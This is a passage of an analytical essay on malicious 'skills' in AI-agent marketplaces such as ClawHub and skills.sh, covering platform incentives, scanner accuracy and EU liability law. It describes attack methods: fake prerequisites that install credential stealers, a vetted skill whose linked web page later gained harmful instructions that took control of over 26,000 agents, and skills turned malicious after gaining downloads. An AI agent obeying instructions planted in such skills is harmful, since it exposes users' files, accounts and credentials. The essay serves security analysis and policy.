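Some of the insecurity would remain whatever the platforms' incentives. Databases once had a problem much like prompt injection, and programmers solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that a database can't execute a customer's name as a command. A language model receives both in one stream of text. Researchers have trained models to give some sources priority over others, but Li and colleagues point out that this can't stop a malicious skill, because its instructions arrive among the trusted ones.

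Review also has limits. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill past a community repository's reviewers and every scanner they tried. The skill only directed agents to a web page, and the researchers added harmful instructions to that page afterwards. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents. They also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight relied on outside instructions that somebody could later change.

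Other weaknesses are easy to fix. A script that downloads other software can specify the exact version, which stops an attacker from substituting a harmful one later. Li and colleagues say that requiring this would take authors very little effort, but the skill specification doesn't require it. Neither technical difficulty nor Anderson's argument explains the omission, since a rule that takes so little effort to follow should drive almost no developers away. Haste is a better explanation. Inexperience is a poor excuse, because the industry had already seen the same problem with browser extensions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) compares the community skill registries with early browser-extension stores, where functionality also came before security.

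### What did the operators choose, and why?

Anthropic's products offer the clearest sign that operators had a choice. On the Claude API, which gives developers access to Anthropic's models, a skill runs inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). In Claude Code, the same skill can run with the user's full rights. Anthropic has since added modes to Claude Code that restrict access to files and the network, but users have to turn them on.

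The scripts run on Anthropic's machines when called through the API and on the user's machine in Claude Code. Anthropic is behaving much as Anderson's British banks did, because it isolates code where it would suffer the damage itself and leaves isolation optional where its customers would. ChatGPT's code interpreter fits this pattern too. In 2023, OpenAI ran the model's code on its own servers, in a sandbox with no internet access, and accepted that this made the tool less useful.

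That is an inference from the pattern, which may have a more innocent explanation. A coding agent has to work on the user's files, so a strict sandbox would make it much less useful. An agent on a provider's server has no such files to reach, so isolating it takes little away from the user.

The stated purposes of these systems don't show whether their operators neglected security to attract developers. OpenAI presented plugins as a safety measure and GPTs as something anyone could build. Li and colleagues describe MCP as a way to avoid duplicated work, and skills as a way to let people without programming skills contribute. The last three are reasons to make add-ons easy to write, as Anderson would expect. But he claimed more specifically that a vendor leaves out security because it fears losing developers. Documenting that motive would require evidence that an operator considered a review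 or a binding declaration and rejected it for that reason. Anthropic does officially advise users to "only install Skills from trusted sources", which leaves the checking to them.

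## Who paid for weak vetting, and what did the operators change?

OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, send messages and execute commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it as a weekend project in November 2025. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it became hugely popular at the end of January, when it still had no security response team and no code review for skills, and attackers arrived that same week.

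### What the attackers stole

The security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, 2026). The skills posed as useful tools, with instructions telling users to install another program first. That program stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat sessions, documents and the keys developers use to log in to servers. About a third of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others targeted prediction-market traders, YouTube viewers and Google Workspace users.

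*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security firm Antiy, notes that a large share of OpenClaw's users are engineers and programmers. They would distrust a program sent by email, but they are less cautious in what looks like a developer community. If they couldn't tell a safe skill from a malicious one, less technical users were unlikely to.

The losses fell on users, as Anderson's argument predicts, but their size is unclear. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. These figures are hard to reconcile with the download counts others published. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* counted almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account, and Antiy counted 14,285 for 60 malicious packages that were still available on 5 February. Even these counts may overstate the number of victims,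 since attackers can inflate them. The attackers spent very little, since publishing was free and, according to Koi, the program that did the stealing rents for $500 to $1,000 a month.

### How many came from one account?

Koi raised its count to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's total of 1,184 is higher but dates from 5 February, so the three figures do not rise in date order. Koi counted what it found as it scanned the marketplace, while Antiy went through ClawHub's historical records, which include packages ClawHub had already removed.

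The counts for the busiest account also differ. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had analysed 314 of the account's skills in early February and said the number was growing. OpenSourceMalware listed 353, and Antiy 677. Antiy's timeline explains most of the gap. It shows that the account posted 354 malicious skills on 31 January alone, which roughly matches the two lower figures, while 677 covers everything up to 5 February. Koi's figure of 335 counts the skills in a campaign, not those from one account.

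A second account posted 390, so the two together posted 90% of Antiy's total. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 malicious skills that the researchers collected and confirmed by hand.

Hardly any honest developer publishes 354 skills in a day, so a daily limit on uploads would have slowed the attack and hindered almost no one else. Inexperience, rather than fear of losing developers, can explain why ClawHub had no such limit.

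Guo and colleagues also found that 607 of the 703 skills used a fake prerequisite. Only 12 tried to take over the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals. Most of the harm therefore came from conventional malware delivered through skills, and the unsolved problem of prompt injection explains little of it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, since it reports prompt injection in 91% of confirmed malicious skills. But it defines prompt injection as any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, and a fake prerequisite can easily fit that definition.

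### The July campaign

In July 2026 attackers used another registry, skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. They copied real skills under similar names, waited for downloads to accumulate and only then added code that stole login credentials. The security firm Zenity (2026) discovered the campaign and presented its research on malicious skills at the Black Hat conference on 6 August.

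One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations. Zenity stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One person or automated system can download a skill many times, and some downloads may have come before the skills turned harmful.

The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them. Li and colleagues point out that this did not help people who had already installed them, because there is no way to recall an installed skill. Copies also survived in other repositories and on a site that had mirrored the listing.

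### Why the percentages differ so much

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from under 1% to almost half. Much of the difference comes from mixing vulnerable, flagged and malicious skills. A vulnerable skill has a weakness, such as careless handling of passwords, but its developer meant no harm. A flagged skill set off a scanner. A malicious skill was built to do harm.

| Skills examined | Malicious | Vulnerable or flagged |
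|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, start of February (2,857) | 11.9% | – |
| ClawHub, all skills up to 3 February (3,984) | 1.9%, confirmed by hand | 13.4% with a critical issue |
| ClawHub, March | – | 46.8% flagged |
| Skills.sh, March | – | 23% flagged |
| SkillsDirectory, March | – | 6% flagged |
| ClawHub, 31 May (67,453) | 0.3% | 37.8% "suspicious" |

The first two rows describe the same marketplace in the same week. The first is from Koi's audit. The second is from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who counted only skills they had checked themselves and ran out of time to check everything their tools flagged. The 0.3% comes from ClawHub's own automated verdicts after it removed the campaign and began blocking malware, so it is weak evidence about January.

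Scanners flag far more skills than are actually malicious, partly because malicious skills are rare. Guo and colleagues tested a scanner that caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills were malicious, the scanner would flag about 98 of them and about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills, but it caught only 22% of the malicious ones. Guo and colleagues had generated most of the malicious skills in the test to cover attacks that are still rare in practice.

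Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tried to find out how many scanner alarms are false. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, where most skill authors keep their files. For skills that two different scanners had flagged, they had a language model read the surrounding software project. A skill that runs system commands, for example, looks less alarming inside a project for managing servers. Of 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

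This figure is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills, and it doesn't show that only 0.52% of alarms are right. The model read a few hundred lines of each project, and a careful attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a harmful skill. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Holzbauer and colleagues also had to leave out ClawHub, the marketplace with the best-documented attack, because its skills aren't linked to GitHub projects.

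Scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compares three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the flagged skills, 82% had a flag from only one scanner, and all three scanners flagged just 0.69% of the whole collection. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal searches files for known malware, and it flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks whether a skill's instructions give the agent too much power. It flagged 7% of the malicious skills but 75% of those judged "suspicious", which means that users should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill was a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not properly disclosed some of the ways it could receive commands.

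### Did the operators tighten their rules?

Anderson's second stage predicts that a winning platform tightens security, partly to keep its customers. ClawHub did tighten, and quickly:

| Change at ClawHub | When | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a skill once three users report it | Early February | Users |
| Scans skills and blocks those it judges malicious | By March | ClawHub, with outside scanners |
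| Checks skills before they enter the catalogue | By the end of May | ClawHub; authors of flagged skills |
| Digital signatures on skills | Proposed in May | – |

The first measure relied on people noticing a problem, often after they had installed the skill. Antiy called it necessary but far from sufficient. Snyk, the security company where Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work, found that one skill ClawHub removed on 3 February was soon back under a nearly identical name, with almost 100 installations.

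Scanning was a real improvement, but between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them. Scanning also doesn't limit what a skill can do after it passes. Unit 42 explains that an installed skill gets the agent's full authority, including access to accounts the user is already logged in to. Isolation modes like Claude Code's would limit the damage, but they remain optional.

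Automatic checks take honest developers almost no time, although a "suspicious" label may put users off. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills at the start of February to about 18,400 on 9 March and 67,000 at the end of May, so scanning didn't stop developers from adding skills. Nobody knows whether ClawHub would have grown faster without it. But the growth suggests that a young platform can add some security without falling behind its competitors, provided the operator does most of the work.

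ClawHub tightened its vetting during its fastest growth, not after it had won the market, which fits Anderson's account badly. Outside researchers had made the danger public, much as the worms did for Microsoft in 2001. ClawHub's changes didn't make other marketplaces safer. When Holzbauer and colleagues examined skills.sh in March, it had scanners but didn't require publishers to log in.

### Does tighter security lock anyone in?

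Nothing ClawHub has done so far makes it hard for authors to leave. Skills use an open format, and an author can publish the same folder elsewhere. An author's reputation is harder to move. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models why this matters.

In the model, developers first invest in agents for a platform, for instance by testing them and building a record of completed tasks. The platform then sets its fees, and it can take everything beyond what a developer could earn by leaving. Developers who foresee this invest less, a problem economists call hold-up. Portability, the right to take that record to a rival that will recognise it, gives developers a better alternative and so a reason to invest more.

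A simplified version shows why a platform might give up some lock-in voluntarily. Suppose each unit of investment is worth 1 to the platform, and a developer could earn *r* from it elsewhere. If developers invest an amount equal to *r*, the platform keeps

profit per developer = r × (1 − r)

With little portability, *r* might be 0.2, and the platform keeps 0.16. If portability raises *r* to 0.5, the platform keeps 0.25, because developers invest more than twice as much. If *r* rises to 0.8, the platform again keeps only 0.16. The platform therefore prefers partial portability, even without counting the business it would lose to rivals.

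In this example, society would gain from more portability than the platform chooses. Xie found that this holds when most of what the platform loses goes to developers and rivals. The result can reverse when moving records does real harm, including security risks such as forged reputations. Better verification makes rivals more willing to accept a record because they can check it, but it also makes leaving the platform easier, so a platform won't always want it.

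Xie's model suggests that security approvals and badges could lock developers in if they were expensive and each platform required its own. OpenAI's review helps a developer inside ChatGPT but not on a rival platform, even if both accept the same skill. Xie's paper is purely theoretical, though, and there is no evidence yet that any operator designs its reviews to lock developers in.

### Moving the cost to those who can prevent the harm

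**Binding permission declarations** would require each skill to list the files and websites it needs, and the agent would block everything else. Skill authors would have to write the list, and users might approve every request without reading it, as many did on early Android phones. Li and colleagues consider these declarations essential because without them nobody can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough. But declarations would have stopped only part of the ClawHub attack, because a fake prerequisite that a user installs by hand runs outside the agent, where the skill's permissions don't apply.

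Verifying publishers' real identities would have helped more. The twelve accounts Antiy identified looked like any other newcomers, and an attacker whose account ClawHub bans can open another. Verification would make that harder, though it would also burden honest developers who prefer to stay anonymous. It wouldn't reveal a publisher's intentions, and attackers could still steal a trusted account.

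**Review before listing** most directly addresses the fake prerequisite. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back every skill with a critical finding until a person has looked at it. That meant 534 of the 3,984 skills in their sample, which is a lot of work for volunteers but not for a large company. Automated checks are far cheaper; Holzbauer and colleagues paid about one cent per skill to have a model read the surrounding project. Review before listing can't catch a skill that turns harmful later, as in July, so marketplaces also need to check updates and be able to disable copies already installed.

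Under **liability**, operators would decide for themselves which checks are worth paying for. Hua and Spier found that platform liability improves vetting when victims can't collect from the publishers who harmed them, as is usually the case with malicious publishers because they are anonymous.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if they weren't negligent, and poor cybersecurity can make a product defective. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

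Most ClawHub victims would probably get nothing under the directive, however. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal data, but a thief can copy a password without destroying or corrupting any data. Stolen cryptocurrency may count as purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which probably includes many skills.

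The directive could discourage vetting. A company that sells an agent can be liable for add-ons it supplies or consents to, but not merely because its agent accepts add-ons. An operator that reviews skills and offers them in its own directory may therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that leaves users to find skills themselves.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, has required software manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they must also assess risks, ship secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Commercial distributors must check that manufacturers have met certain requirements. But the Act's preamble says that hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market,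 so a free marketplace like ClawHub may not have to do these checks. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter obligations and face no fines.

These exemptions respond to the serious objection that legal duties, like security reviews, are hardest on small developers. A volunteer who writes skills for free may give up, and strict duties could then protect large incumbents from competition.

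The objection is strong against duties on authors but much weaker against duties on marketplaces and agent makers, because one scanner or sandbox protects every user and requires little work from authors. An exemption for small or non-commercial operators would have covered ClawHub, which was both when attackers arrived a few days after OpenClaw became popular. A better rule would base a marketplace's duties on the number of installations it handles, whoever runs it.
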